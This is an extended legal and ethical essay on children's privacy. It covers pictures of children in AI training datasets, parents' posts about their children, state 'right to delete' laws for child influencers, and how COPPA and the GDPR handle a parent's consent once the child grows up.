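Meta and the people who built the two datasets can all reply that the pictures were public before they used them. This argument has some merit. If Maya's picture was on an open web page for ten years, she can't reasonably blame a dataset for letting strangers see it. The Cologne court similarly reasoned that training on public posts would not normally cause new social or professional trouble, since anyone could already read them.

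But "public" covers many situations. Human Rights Watch found pictures of Australian children that did not seem to turn up in any online search. Some came from photographers families had hired, and one came from an "unlisted" YouTube video, which people could find only with the link. A mother who sends a link to twenty relatives has not published a picture in the way a newspaper does.

The defence also assumes that permission to look covers every other use. Someone who sits by an uncurtained window accepts that passers-by may glance in, but not that they may measure her face. A 2025 column in The Irish Times makes the related point that parents now have to think about who processes their pictures as well as who sees them. Some now photograph their children only from behind, which does not protect pictures that were already online in 2006.

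The best reply to the defence is that Maya's father published the picture when she was three, and she never published anything herself. Once they are old enough to mind, some people in her position ask their parents to take such pictures down. An adult who posts her own picture can decide how much risk to take, but Maya was exposed to the risk without having a choice. Some uses of her picture may not wrong her, but a developer can't cite the upload as her agreement and has to defend each use by its likely effects on her.

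Developers can't ask billions of people for consent, and they can't ask most of the children because nobody knows who they are. Identifying them might require face recognition, which some of them would object to. But developers could leave many of the children out, or at least hide their faces. Hong and colleagues studied CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion entries. Its download program blurs faces by default, and its curators found that models trained to match pictures with text did about as well with blurred faces as without. Blurring would presumably harm image generators more, because they have to learn to draw faces.

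Face blurring is unreliable. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's tool missed at least 100 million faces, and users can switch it off. The dataset's list of face locations also makes the faces easier to extract. Developers who want to leave children out would therefore have to remove recognisable pictures of them before releasing a dataset, and accept that they will miss some.

Face-recognition software already does worse on children than on adults, and a general model trained on few pictures of children may also work badly for them. Developers could get some of the pictures they need by paying adults for photographs of their own childhoods. If a developer leaves Maya's beach picture out, she can still offer it when she is twenty.

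## Parents' posts about their children and the right to delete them at eighteen

Maya's father didn't expect researchers to copy his holiday pictures into a face-recognition dataset. But Maya might object to the album even if nobody had copied it. Researchers call it "sharenting" when parents post pictures, videos or stories about their children online.

A lab that films a child or a biobank that keeps her blood must first ask her parents for permission, and an ethics board usually reviews how it asks. A mother who posts a video of her daughter needs no one else's permission, and if the video earns money, she has a financial reason to post it. Several American states have recently given some children who appear in such posts the right to have them removed, in most cases once the children turn eighteen.

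### What children dislike about their parents' posts

Moser, Chen and Schoenebeck (2017), in *Parents’ and Children’s Preferences about Parents Sharing about Children on Social Media*, surveyed 331 American parents, each with one child aged 10 to 17. Parents and children agreed that the parents posted about the child every few weeks, and both rated the amount of information as about right. They differed over permission. On a scale from 1 (parents should never ask before posting) to 4 (they should always ask), the children averaged 2.80 and the parents 2.57. The parents admitted that they asked less often than they should, with an average of 2.13. (One table in the paper prints the first two figures the other way round, but the text supports this reading.)

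The difference between parents and children is small, though the survey may understate it. Moser and colleagues collected 1,900 responses from parents and 740 from children but got only 331 usable pairs. Parents had to pass the survey on to their child, and those who were fighting with the child about Facebook were probably less likely to do so.

The children also listed what parents may and may not post. They were happy with sports results, praise and cheerful family pictures. They disliked pictures of themselves in the bath or with bad hair, stories about getting into trouble, and anything about their boyfriends or girlfriends. One child objected to posts that show "what they are really like at home".

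For *Sharenting*, Ouvrein and Verswijvel (2019) held six group discussions with 46 Flemish pupils aged 12 to 14. Most accepted that parents post about their children and understood why. But they wanted parents to avoid embarrassing or overly personal posts, not to post too often, and to ask the child first from about age thirteen.

Not all of the pupils cared about the fourth limit. One said her parents didn't need to ask, because they would never post a picture she wouldn't post herself. Another called posting without permission "a privacy violation". The first pupil saw being asked only as a way to keep bad pictures offline, which a parent with good judgement doesn't need. The second would presumably mind even a flattering picture if nobody had asked her.

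Objecting to what a parent posts is different from objecting to not being asked, and the research could separate the two better. Neither study asked children how they would feel about a nice picture posted without their permission. *Parents' Sharenting Behaviours*, a 2025 literature review, reports that children resent sharing without consent, particularly when the material is personal or embarrassing, which combines the two complaints. The best evidence that some children care about permission for its own sake comes from Moser's survey, in which children were content with how much their parents posted but still wanted to be asked more often.

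Other surveys agree that a sizeable minority mind, though their figures vary a lot with the question:

- In a survey of 249 American parent-child pairs led by Alexis Hiniker, children were twice as likely as parents to object to posting without permission, according to WHYY's *Kids don’t like it when parents share too much about them*.
- The American Psychiatric Association cites a 2024 survey by Englander in which more than half of teenagers' parents had never asked them for permission, but only 25% of the teenagers wished they had.
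- Coelho (2025), in *Smile for the camera*, cites EU Kids Online, a 2020 survey in 19 countries. On average, 20% of children said their parents had posted about them without consent, and Coelho puts the share who had asked for a removal at 14%.

The European Commission reports that the share of children who had asked their parents to take something down ranged from 3% in Lithuania to 29% in Romania.

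Some of the Flemish pupils asked their parents to delete a picture, but the parents refused because they thought it was adorable. A few of these pupils got hold of a parent's phone and deleted the post themselves.

### Whether teenagers can speak for adults

Most of these studies asked people who were still living with their parents. Twelve-year-olds worry about what their classmates will think, and a picture that embarrasses them now may amuse them as adults. Other worries may grow with age. Most of the Flemish pupils thought parents could post nearly anything about a baby because nobody would recognise the child later. An adult who knows about face recognition, or whose name and date of birth are in the caption, might disagree.

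The few studies of young adults seem to conflict. The American Psychiatric Association cites a 2025 survey by Baker and colleagues in which 60% of young adults whose parents had posted about them reported negative experiences related to the posts. But *From the Childhood Past*, another survey of young adults, found that those whose parents had posted about them were more accepting of the practice than those whose parents had not.

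Both results can be right, because someone may remember an embarrassing post and still think parents should be free to share pictures. The acceptance in the second result is real, but growing up with the posts may have shaped it, so it is weak evidence that a child from a more private family would come to feel the same way.

More research on grown children would help. *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research* (2026), which the Irish and French data protection regulators commissioned, is about parents' practices and attitudes. Moser's and Ouvrein's samples came from ordinary families, so they provide little evidence about children whose parents made a living from filming them.

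Some of those children have spoken for themselves as adults. Shari Franke, whose mother ran a popular family channel and later went to prison for child abuse, campaigned for Utah's deletion law. Alyson Stoner, a former child performer, supported California's. In Senator Steve Padilla's press release on the bill, *“Right to Delete” Legislation for Social Media Child Performers*, Stoner says it gives children "the right to their own image".

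People who campaign for such laws have probably had worse experiences than most, but a right to delete on request doesn't depend on most people wanting it. Adults who object to their parents' posts can ask for deletion without affecting anyone who wants to leave their own childhood videos up.

### A request in Utah

Suppose a mother in Utah runs a family video channel. The year her daughter Nora is nine, Nora appears in 40% of the channel's minutes, and the channel earns $200,000 after costs. One video shows Nora sobbing because she can't go to a friend's party. Another shows her happily baking with her grandmother. At nineteen, Nora wants both taken down. She finds the first humiliating. The second is harmless, but she never chose to spend her childhood in front of strangers.

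The Utah Legislature's *Child Actor Regulations* (2025) cover Nora because she passed two thresholds in the same calendar year. She appeared in at least 30% of the creator's content, on a monthly average, and the creator earned at least $150,000. Her request would go through these steps:

1. Nora sends it to the platform, which may check her age and ask her to identify the videos.
2. The platform has three business days to tell her mother.
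3. Her mother has ten business days to delete the videos, edit Nora out, or refuse and give a reason.
4. If her mother refuses, the platform has three business days to tell Nora.
5. Nora can then sue her mother.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, Nora will wait sixteen business days, or just over three weeks, to learn that her mother has refused. A court must then consider the emotional harm or substantial embarrassment that each video causes Nora, her mother's interests in it, and the public interest it serves. The law doesn't tell the court how to weigh these factors.

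Nora would probably win on the first video. The test is what a reasonable person in her situation would feel, and most nineteen-year-olds would hate to have that scene online. Her mother has an interest in the advertising money, but the public would lose very little.

Nora would find it much harder to get the baking video deleted. A reasonable person might feel no distress about it, so she has little to weigh against her mother's interests. Utah's test therefore helps people who dislike what a post shows much more than people who object that nobody asked them.

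If Nora wins, the court must award her actual damages and legal costs, though money her mother paid her earlier can reduce the award. The law treats children differently if their parents paid them about what a professional child performer with a representative would have earned. These children can still ask for deletion, but they can recover only for harm suffered after they turned eighteen, and they have three years to sue.

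Most children in Nora's position would instead get a share of the earnings under a formula. If Nora was the only child on the channel and her share stayed at 40% all year, her mother would owe her 40% of half the income, or $40,000. This amount is fair pay for work, but it doesn't show that Nora agreed to do it. Whelan (2026) similarly finds in *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy* that laws about children's earnings do little, if anything, to protect their privacy.

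### The same request in California

California's state assembly passed SB 1247 by 79 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1247* (2026), applies to parents, guardians and other family members who were paid for images or videos of the child. It has the same 30% threshold as Utah's law but no minimum income.

If Nora's family lived in California, she could use a tool on the platform to send her request to her mother, either directly or through the company, which would have three business days to pass it on. Her mother would then have ten business days to delete both videos or edit Nora out of them. The law would not let her mother refuse by giving reasons, even for the baking video, which is harmless.

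If her mother ignored the request, Nora could claim $3,000 for each day of delay, plus any actual damages and her legal fees. After 67 days, the daily charges alone would total $201,000, more than the channel earned in the year Nora was nine. Few parents would wait that long, so the daily charge may get more videos deleted than court orders do.

Nora could also ask for an injunction, a court order to take the videos down. The judge would have to consider emotional harm or embarrassment to Nora, the risk of harassment or danger to her, her loss of control of personal information, and harm to her future opportunities. Loss of control could apply to nearly any video that she doesn't want online, including the baking one. The list leaves out her mother's interests and the public's, though it doesn't expressly forbid a judge to consider them.

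Utah lets Nora argue that the videos harm her, while California comes close to treating them as hers to withdraw. California's approach makes more sense if the problem with proxy consent is that Nora never gave it herself.

### Minnesota and France

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Compensation for Internet Content Creation* lets children request the removal of content showing them once they turn thirteen, and they can still do so as adults. Whoever posted the content or controls the account must then remove it, with no balancing test. The rule took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Minnesota House Research Department. By coincidence, thirteen is also roughly the age from which the Flemish pupils wanted their parents to ask permission.

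It is unclear whether this rule applies to unpaid parents. The removal clause doesn't mention payment or a 30% threshold, so on its own it would cover a holiday album that a father posted without pay. But it is in a section about paid video-making, and under another clause, nothing in that section affects anyone other than the "content creator" and the minor who did the work. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes defines a content creator as someone who makes videos for compensation. A court could reasonably read the two clauses together and decide that unpaid parents are exempt.

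A right to delete posts at thirteen would also be hard to use, because the child would have to make the demand of a parent she depends on, and sue that parent if the answer was no. Whelan worries about such lawsuits at any age, and quotes a psychologist who thinks court battles tend to make family rifts worse whoever wins.

France tries to address the problem before parents post. Whelan describes a law of 19 February 2024 that makes both parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's image and requires them to involve the child in decisions according to age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a judge can stop one from publishing pictures without the other's approval. In extreme cases, where the pictures compromise the child's dignity, parents can lose their authority over the child's image.

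This comes closer to what many children in the surveys asked for, since it gives them a say before the picture goes up. It works best when the parents disagree, because one of them then has a reason to go to court. If both parents enjoy running the channel, the child may have no adult on her side. (A grown person in France may also have a general right to erasure under data protection law.)

### Children the laws leave out

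Maya would get nothing under Utah's or California's laws, because her father never earned money from his album. The same is probably true of most of the children Moser surveyed, whose parents posted about them every few weeks. The laws, which legislators based on the rules for child actors, fit family businesses much better than ordinary families.

Whether a parent is paid for a post is a poor guide to how much it harms the child. An unpaid clip of a tantrum can reach millions of people, and a classmate can find an unpaid bath picture as easily as a sponsored one. There is still reason to treat paid channels differently, because they usually have more viewers and a parent who depends on the income is less likely to notice that a child has had enough.

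The 30% threshold produces odd results even among paid channels. If Nora had four sisters and her mother featured each girl in a different fifth of the videos, none of them would reach 30%. Every video would show a child, but none of the girls could use either law.

California also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the share. Suppose Nora had appeared in every video her mother made for three years, and her mother then ran a cookery channel for ten. If her mother posted at a steady rate, Nora would be in only 23% of the total. Utah avoids this problem by counting one calendar year at a time.

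Each law has other gaps. Utah's covers only videos, so Nora couldn't use it against a page of photographs. It also excludes children who had a formal employment agreement and someone other than the creator to negotiate for them, perhaps because legislators assumed a contract would protect them. California's covers photographs, but only if a relative posted them, which excludes a paid channel run by a family friend or a dance teacher. Under both laws, a fifteen-year-old has to wait until eighteen to request deletion.

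For ordinary families, Moser and colleagues suggest changing the software so that a parent could tag a child in a post and the child could approve or reject it before it appeared, choosing a reason from a menu. This would address complaints about both posting without permission and unflattering photos. It wouldn't help babies, or children whose parents don't tag them.

### Copies and models trained on the videos

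Utah's law lets Nora ask her mother to delete a post "from the social media platform" or edit her out of it. California's requires her mother to delete or edit what she shared on the platform, and Minnesota's puts the duty on whoever posted the content or controls the account. None of these laws mentions copies that other people have saved, and Nora's mother couldn't get those back even if one did.

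Whelan thinks this is a serious weakness, because viewers can take screenshots or download a video long before the child in it turns eighteen. He quotes a vlogger's child who wrote that her mother had tried to get a video removed but "it's downloaded and online forever". The deletion laws don't give Nora a claim against strangers who repost her videos, though she could pursue them under other laws.

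California's law doesn't mention trained models either. Suppose a company had collected the baking video when Nora was twelve and used it to train a video generator. Her mother could comply fully with the law by deleting the post. Even if she had sold the company the footage, she would not have to tell it about the deletion request, and the company would not have to do anything.

Montana's law, passed in 2025, is a partial exception because it puts the duty on the platform. Whelan reports that the platform must take all reasonable steps to delete a video segment permanently, and that the grown child doesn't have to give a reason. This might cover copies on the company's own servers that a parent can't delete. But a model trained on a video is not a video segment in any ordinary sense, so the wording gives Nora little help if the platform has already trained on her videos.

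An earlier draft of Utah's bill included a similar duty, requiring the platform to remove a video if the creator didn't, unless it found that the public interest outweighed the harm. The final version left the duty with the creator. Whelan notes that this avoids a conflict with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and says the same law could be an obstacle to Montana's approach. Placing the duty on the parent is therefore the legally safest option, but the parent has the least power over copies.

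Deleting a video can keep it out of some future training sets, but if the right to delete begins at eighteen, companies have up to eighteen years to collect the video first.

### Free speech and the family's story

Any law that makes someone take down a truthful video restricts speech. In *A free speech activist on child influencer laws* by Lorenz and Katiyar (2025), Pratika Katiyar warns that Utah's law could apply to journalists, because it defines a content creator as anyone who produces social media content. Katiyar imagines a teenage activist who leads an important protest in Utah and a few years later asks reporters to delete their coverage of it. The court's three factors are subjective, so a small news outlet couldn't be sure of winning and might avoid stories about minors altogether. Katiyar points to an Italian news site that closed because of the cost of removal requests and lawsuits.

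The activist's deletion request would almost certainly fail in Utah. She would have had to fill 30% of a reporter's videos for a year, and the reporter would have had to earn $150,000 from them. A reporter who made a long series about her might meet both thresholds, but could refuse the request, and a court would have to consider the public interest in the series. Katiyar mentions the income threshold but not the 30% one, which does more to protect news coverage.

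The worry has more force in Minnesota, where the removal clause has no public-interest exception and the definition of a content creator isn't limited to relatives. The state exempts minors who appear incidentally in videos of public events such as concerts and sports matches, but a minor who leads a protest isn't in the video incidentally.

California's law doesn't apply to journalists unless they are filming their own relatives, but it could still remove material the public has good reason to see. Suppose that at seventeen Nora made a cruel speech about immigrants on her mother's channel, and at thirty-five she is running for governor. She could demand that her mother delete the video within ten business days. Voters would lose important information, and the law doesn't require a judge to consider that loss. An exception for matters of real public concern would not weaken the right to deletion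 for most grown children.

Edmund (2025), in *The Coming Wave of Child Influencer Regulation*, raises the separate problem that videos may be evidence. Police investigating how a parent treated her children might need the scenes the children most want deleted. The answer is probably to remove such videos from public view and keep a sealed copy.

Nora's mother has a case too. She might have started the channel when she was alone all day with a baby, and in the party video she might talk about her exhaustion while Nora cries upstairs. Other mothers wrote to thank her. The story is hers as well as Nora's, and memoirists have long written about their children. Moser and colleagues add that children who grow up with no online record may feel left out, so posting nothing isn't necessarily better for the child.

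Nora can accept most of this and still ask for the videos to come down. Her mother can keep the recordings at home and show them to relatives. She can also write about those years, since neither Utah's law nor California's applies to text. Both laws let her mother edit a video instead of deleting it, so she could keep the part where she talks about being tired.

Editing a post is harder than it sounds in Utah, where Nora can ask her mother to cut her name and any spoken story about her as well as her face. Her mother would have to remove what she says about Nora's tears, even if Nora isn't shown. California requires only that Nora is no longer "featured", a term the law doesn't define.

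The mother's claim is strong when it concerns her own experience, but much weaker when it concerns a recognisable child on a channel that earns money. She could have told other parents she was exhausted without showing Nora's face. If she says viewers would have been less interested, she admits that the channel relied on Nora.

### Whelan's presumption of privacy

Whelan would like to keep parents from publishing the most harmful posts, and concentrates on those that reveal a child's physical or mental health. The proposal starts from a comparison between parents and doctors. A doctor has to learn private things about a patient, and may share them with others involved in the patient's care but not with the public. Parents also have to learn about their children's illnesses, and children have even less choice about this than patients do, because they can't pick a different parent.

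Whelan derives a "presumption of privacy" from this. Under it, parents could tell a child's teachers and doctors whatever they need to know but should not post health information that identifies the child online, whether or not anyone pays them. A parent could overcome the presumption by showing that the value of the disclosure outweighs the damage to the child's trust.

Whelan proposes to enforce the rule partly by educating parents and partly through the platforms. Before publishing a post, a user would have to state whether it includes information about a child and, if so, whether it reveals health information that identifies the child. If the user answered yes to both questions, the post could be locked. Because people can lie, companies would also use software to look for such posts, and they would suspend accounts that broke the rule and warn other platforms about them. Users could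 appeal.

New laws would cover any posts that got through. A child of any age could ask for a post to be deleted, and the account holder would have to agree at once. Teachers, healthcare providers and other adults involved in the child's care could ask too, but they would have to give reasons, partly to stop divorced parents from using the rule against each other.

Whelan answers the free-speech objection by arguing that parents' rights have never been absolute. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that the state may limit these rights to protect children's welfare, and wrote that parents may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose for themselves. Whelan also stresses that the presumption covers only a narrow category of speech and leaves parents free to post about everything else.

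The proposal's narrowness is an advantage. It easily meets Millum's demand for a reason why a particular choice matters, since most adults want to decide who knows about their illnesses. Unlike the laws in Utah and California, the proposal also protects children whose parents post for free. But its main rule wouldn't cover Nora's party video or Maya's beach picture.

The software is the weakest part, because to find posts about sick children, a platform would have to examine everyone's posts for signs of children and illness. It would then build up the kind of sensitive record that Whelan wants to keep from strangers. The software would also make mistakes. It might apply the same lock to a father asking a small parents' group about his baby's rash as to a mother filming a hospital stay for a million followers.

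A lighter version could ask the questions without the scanning. If a parent answered yes to both, the platform could offer to send the post to a short list of relatives, or to publish it without the child's name and face. The father would still get his advice, and his daughter would have much less to delete when she grew up.

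## Who holds consent to children's data in American and European law

Besides what their parents post, children hand over a great deal of data themselves by typing, tapping and talking to apps. American and European law both give parents a say over such data while a child is young, but the two differ greatly in how they treat the child once grown.

Suppose a father signs up his eight-year-old son, Felix, for an app that teaches reading. Felix reads stories aloud, and the app corrects his mistakes. The company keeps the recordings, along with his name and the words he got wrong, and wants to use them to train speech-recognition software. Felix loses interest in the app at ten. At twenty, he learns that the company still has the recordings, and he wants it to delete them.

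### The father's rights in the United States

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, implements the law through the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (current text in eCFR). The rule covers commercial websites and apps aimed at children under thirteen, and others whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under that age.

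Before the reading company collects Felix's personal information, which includes recordings of his voice, it must tell his father how it plans to use the information and get his consent. It must also make a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is a parent, for instance by asking for a signed form or a card payment. If it makes a material change to its practices, it must ask him again. His father can review what the company has collected. He can also forbid further use or have the data deleted, but the company may then close Felix's account.

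Felix has none of these rights. A biobank will often seek a twelve-year-old's assent before taking his blood, but COPPA doesn't require a company to ask what he thinks, and Felix's father could have the recordings deleted even if Felix objected. According to the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, the law's primary goal is to "place parents in control".

A company doesn't always have to ask a parent. If Felix's school had chosen the app, the school could have consented on his father's behalf, though the FTC's guide allows this only for educational use and no other commercial purpose. The rule also lets an app record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the audio only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately. A reading app built this way might still be able to correct Felix's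 pronunciation, and it would leave no data for him to delete at twenty.

### Separate consent for AI training

The FTC (2025) amended the rule to account for newer technology, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with nearly all of the changes. Under the old rule, Felix's father could already let the company use the recordings itself but refuse to let it pass them on. Now the company must get his separate consent before disclosing them to a third party, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the app.

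The FTC counts a disclosure as integral if the company can't provide what the customer is asking for without it. In its commentary on the amendments, it wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. So if the company wants to sell Felix's recordings to a speech-software firm, his father must agree to that separately. The company may ask him when he signs up or later, but it can't trick him into agreeing or keep Felix off the app if he refuses.

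This is an improvement on a single form like the one Ruth's parents signed. Some critics told the FTC that a second request would cause "consent fatigue", and no doubt some parents will click yes to both. But the parents Boor and colleagues filmed answered quite differently about different audiences, which suggests that many parents would read the second question.

The FTC's statement about AI is in its commentary, and the rule itself doesn't mention AI. A company could therefore argue in court that the FTC has read "integral" too narrowly, but it would struggle to show that training another firm's model is integral to a child's reading lesson.

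The separate consent applies only to disclosure, so on the most natural reading a company that trains its own model needs only ordinary consent. The company must tell Felix's father how it intends to use the recordings, and if it began training on them without having mentioned this, that would very probably be a material change and it would need to ask again. But if the sign-up notice lists "developing our speech technology" among the purposes, his father accepts that along with everything else. COPPA's ban on making a child disclose more information than an activity needs doesn't help here, because Felix has to read aloud to use the app anyway.

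Somewhat oddly, a start-up that sends its recordings to an outside lab for training needs two consents, while a large company that does the training itself needs one. Felix may prefer the large company because fewer organisations would have his voice. If he objects to being training data at all, it makes no difference to him which organisation does the training.

A contractor that runs the app's speech recognition doesn't count as a third party if it uses the recordings for nothing else. If it keeps them to improve its own products, the reading company needs the separate consent.

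### How long the company may keep the recordings

The amended rule forbids companies to keep a child's information indefinitely. They may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which they collected it, and they must publish a policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deletion. Epic Games wanted to keep players' scores and purchases indefinitely, and the certification programme kidSAFE wanted an exception for products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused both, but it accepts that a company may keep data for a set period after a child last uses its service.

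For Felix, this limit may matter more than his father's right to delete. If the policy allows two years after last use, the company must delete the recordings when he is twelve, even if neither he nor his father remembers the app. But then he can't get them back. If his family later asks for a copy, the FTC's guide allows the company to reply that it no longer has any information about him.

How long a company may keep a child's data depends largely on which purposes it has listed. The FTC had proposed to forbid keeping data "for a secondary purpose", but dropped the phrase because it confused people and because a company may have several purposes as long as it discloses them. A company that lists speech research can argue for a longer period than one that lists only reading lessons, but it would still have to explain why it needs a child's mistakes from ten years ago.

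The FTC said much less about models. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2025) identifies three questions that it left open:

- whether a company needs the new consent to train on data it collected before the amendments took effect
- what the company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training
- how the duty to delete applies to training data.

The rule defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it "in the normal course of business". A company could argue that it has deleted Felix's recordings if its speech model can't play them back. But the FTC has ordered some companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

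### What changes at thirteen and eighteen

COPPA has no provision for when a child turns thirteen. Once Felix does, the company can collect new data from him without COPPA consent from anyone. It doesn't have to tell him what his father agreed to, and he gains no right to review or delete the old recordings.

It isn't clear whether Felix's father keeps those rights. The rule gives them to "a parent whose child has provided personal information", and defines a child as someone under thirteen. His father could argue that Felix was a child when he made the recordings, but the company could reply that he no longer is. The retention limit is easier to apply because it covers information collected from a child, whatever his age now.

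Nothing changes when Felix turns eighteen either. He can complain to the FTC, which may seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but doesn't resolve individual disputes. If the company has followed the rule, he has no violation to report. He may have a general right to deletion under a state privacy law, depending on where he lives. The state laws on family videos wouldn't help him because they cover people who post videos of children.

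It is strange that the law requires the father's consent because Felix is too young to decide, but gives Felix no say once he is old enough. The law's origins may explain this. According to the FTC's guide, Congress worried that young children were especially vulnerable to marketers. A list of toys that an eight-year-old wants is worth little to an advertiser twelve years later, but a recording of his voice stays valuable for much longer to a company that wants to teach software how children speak.

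The 2026 developments don't fill this gap. In February the FTC announced that it would not take action against companies for collecting personal information solely to check users' ages, and that it planned another review of the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* adds that state attorneys general can also enforce COPPA and have sued under it. In August Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0, a bill for teenagers, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026). New rights for teenagers might help Felix at fourteen, but they would do little for him at twenty unless they lasted into adulthood and covered data from before he was thirteen.

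### The father's consent in Europe

If the family lived in the European Union, the GDPR would apply. Article 8 lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of sixteen, though each country may lower this age to as little as thirteen. A parent must give or authorise consent for children below the age their country sets. At fourteen, Felix could therefore consent for himself in some EU countries but not in others.

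Under Article 7(3), people may withdraw their consent at any time, and a company must make this as easy as giving it. The article doesn't specify what happens to a parent's consent when the child is old enough to decide. The European Data Protection Board, whose job is to see that countries apply the GDPR consistently, addresses this in its guidelines on consent. Once Felix reaches the age of digital consent, he may confirm, modify or withdraw the consent his father gave. If he does nothing, it remains valid. The company must tell him that he can withdraw it.

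The board treats the father's agreement as lasting until Felix ends it, rather than treating Felix's silence as his own agreement. This fits the board's general position, repeated in a short summary (EDPB, 2026), that silence and inactivity are not consent. CIPL, a privacy policy centre, had recommended in *GDPR Implementation in Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018) that a parent's consent stay valid in this way.

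The rule works well for a teenager who still uses the app. He would probably see the notice, and he might be annoyed if the app locked him out on his birthday because he had ignored an email. It works much less well for Felix, who left at ten. The arrangement resembles what Giesbertz and colleagues call a thick opt-out only if the notice reaches him, which it may not. The EDPB advises companies to collect little information, such as a parent's contact details, when they check the parent's consent. This protects the family's privacy, but six years later the company may have only his father's old email address.

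A parent's consent can also lapse even if the child never objects. The board considers consent invalid once the use of the data has changed considerably, so permission to record Felix's reading lessons would not cover using the recordings to train call-centre software.

### Withdrawing consent and erasing the recordings

Suppose a company trained a model on recordings of Felix when he was nine, with his father's valid consent, and Felix withdraws that consent at twenty. The company must stop using the recordings for the purposes his father agreed to, and delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. But under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful, so the training remains lawful.

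This is fair to the company, which had no way to ask Felix what he would want at twenty. But the right to withdraw protects people less the later they can use it, and someone who was eight when his father consented has to wait years.

Felix can also ask the company to erase the recordings. ICO's *How does the right to erasure apply to children?*, a guide by the UK's data protection regulator, quotes Article 17(1)(f), which covers data that a company collected in connection with offering an online service to a child. Unlike Nora in Utah, Felix wouldn't have to show that the recordings harm or embarrass him. The company would normally have a month to respond and couldn't charge him.

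Recital 65, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, describes the right to erasure as particularly relevant to people who consented as children without being fully aware of the risks, and as still available to them once they are adults. Felix never consented; his father did it for him. But it would be perverse to protect someone who consented at sixteen more strongly than someone whose father consented for him when he was eight. The ICO accepts that a person can request erasure even if someone else gave the consent.

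The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and scientific research. The research exception may be wide, since recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded work. The reading company might claim that its speech software is research. A regulator could well reject that claim for a commercial product, but Felix couldn't count on it.

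He may also have trouble proving which recordings are his. If the company has removed the names and can no longer identify him, it doesn't have to collect more information just to answer his request. He would have to supply information that links him to the recordings, such as the email address his father used in 2026.

### When a company doesn't need consent

Felix can withdraw consent only if the company relied on consent to use his data. The GDPR has six legal grounds for using personal data, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that none ranks above the others. A company may rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent, as Meta did in the Cologne case. The reading company could ask Felix's father to consent to the lessons and rely on legitimate interests for the training. Neither his father nor Felix, at sixteen, would then be able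 to prevent the training by refusing or withdrawing consent.

The company would have to pass a test with three steps:

1. It must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Building speech software would probably qualify, since the board gives developing a chat assistant as an example.
2. It must need the data for that interest, with no less intrusive way to pursue it. The company might fail here if it could get enough recordings from families who had agreed to training.
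3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override its own. Article 6 adds that they may do so "in particular where the data subject is a child".

In the third step, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as the nature of the service and their relationship with the company. An eight-year-old reading a story about a badger has no expectations about speech models, so a regulator would presumably have to ask what his father could have expected. The parent's understanding would then stand in for the child's, even without consent.

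It is also uncertain how much the extra weight for children counts once Felix is twenty, since the recordings are of him as a child. It seems best to keep protecting those recordings, because a company could otherwise gain by waiting for its users to grow up.

If the company relies on legitimate interests, Felix can object on grounds specific to his situation, and the company must then show compelling interests that override his. This right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent, which requires no reason.

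The EDPB's guidelines require a company to choose a legal ground before it collects data, and forbid it to switch from consent to legitimate interests because the consent turned out to be faulty. Another paragraph of the guidelines is less strict and rules out only a silent change of ground after someone withdraws consent. The restriction protects people from agreeing to one legal ground and having their data processed under another, but it also gives companies a reason not to ask for consent in the first place.

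COPPA is stricter on this point. With a few listed exceptions, a company needs a parent's consent before it uses data it collected from a child under thirteen, even if it is convinced that its interests outweigh the child's. American law therefore makes it harder to use Felix's recordings without asking anyone, but European law gives Felix more ways to object later.

### When the GDPR applies to a trained model

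Deleting the recordings would leave the speech model in place. Under Opinion 28/2024, Felix's rights over the model depend on whether it is anonymous. To be anonymous, the chances of someone extracting personal data from the model and of obtaining such data by querying it must both be insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case and must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A model that has learned how children tend to pronounce "th" might be anonymous, but one that can imitate Felix's voice probably wouldn't be.

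The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully, as the reading company would have done if it had needed the father's consent and never got it. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach affects its present use. If another company runs it, regulators should consider whether that company properly checked how the model was developed. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even though the training was unlawful.

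This makes sense for a law about personal data, since an anonymous model contains none. But it would be little consolation to Felix, because the company could keep benefiting from recordings it had no right to use. Regulators can still act against the unlawful training, which gives companies some reason to care about consent.

The European rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the regulation's text. The EDPB's April 2026 summary still gives the same age limits and right to withdraw consent.

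### When father and son disagree in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and children there can consent to online services from the age of thirteen. The data protection regulator, the ICO, tells companies to erase data that people provided as children whenever possible, especially if the children probably didn't understand the implications. An adult can usually request erasure without involving the parent who consented.

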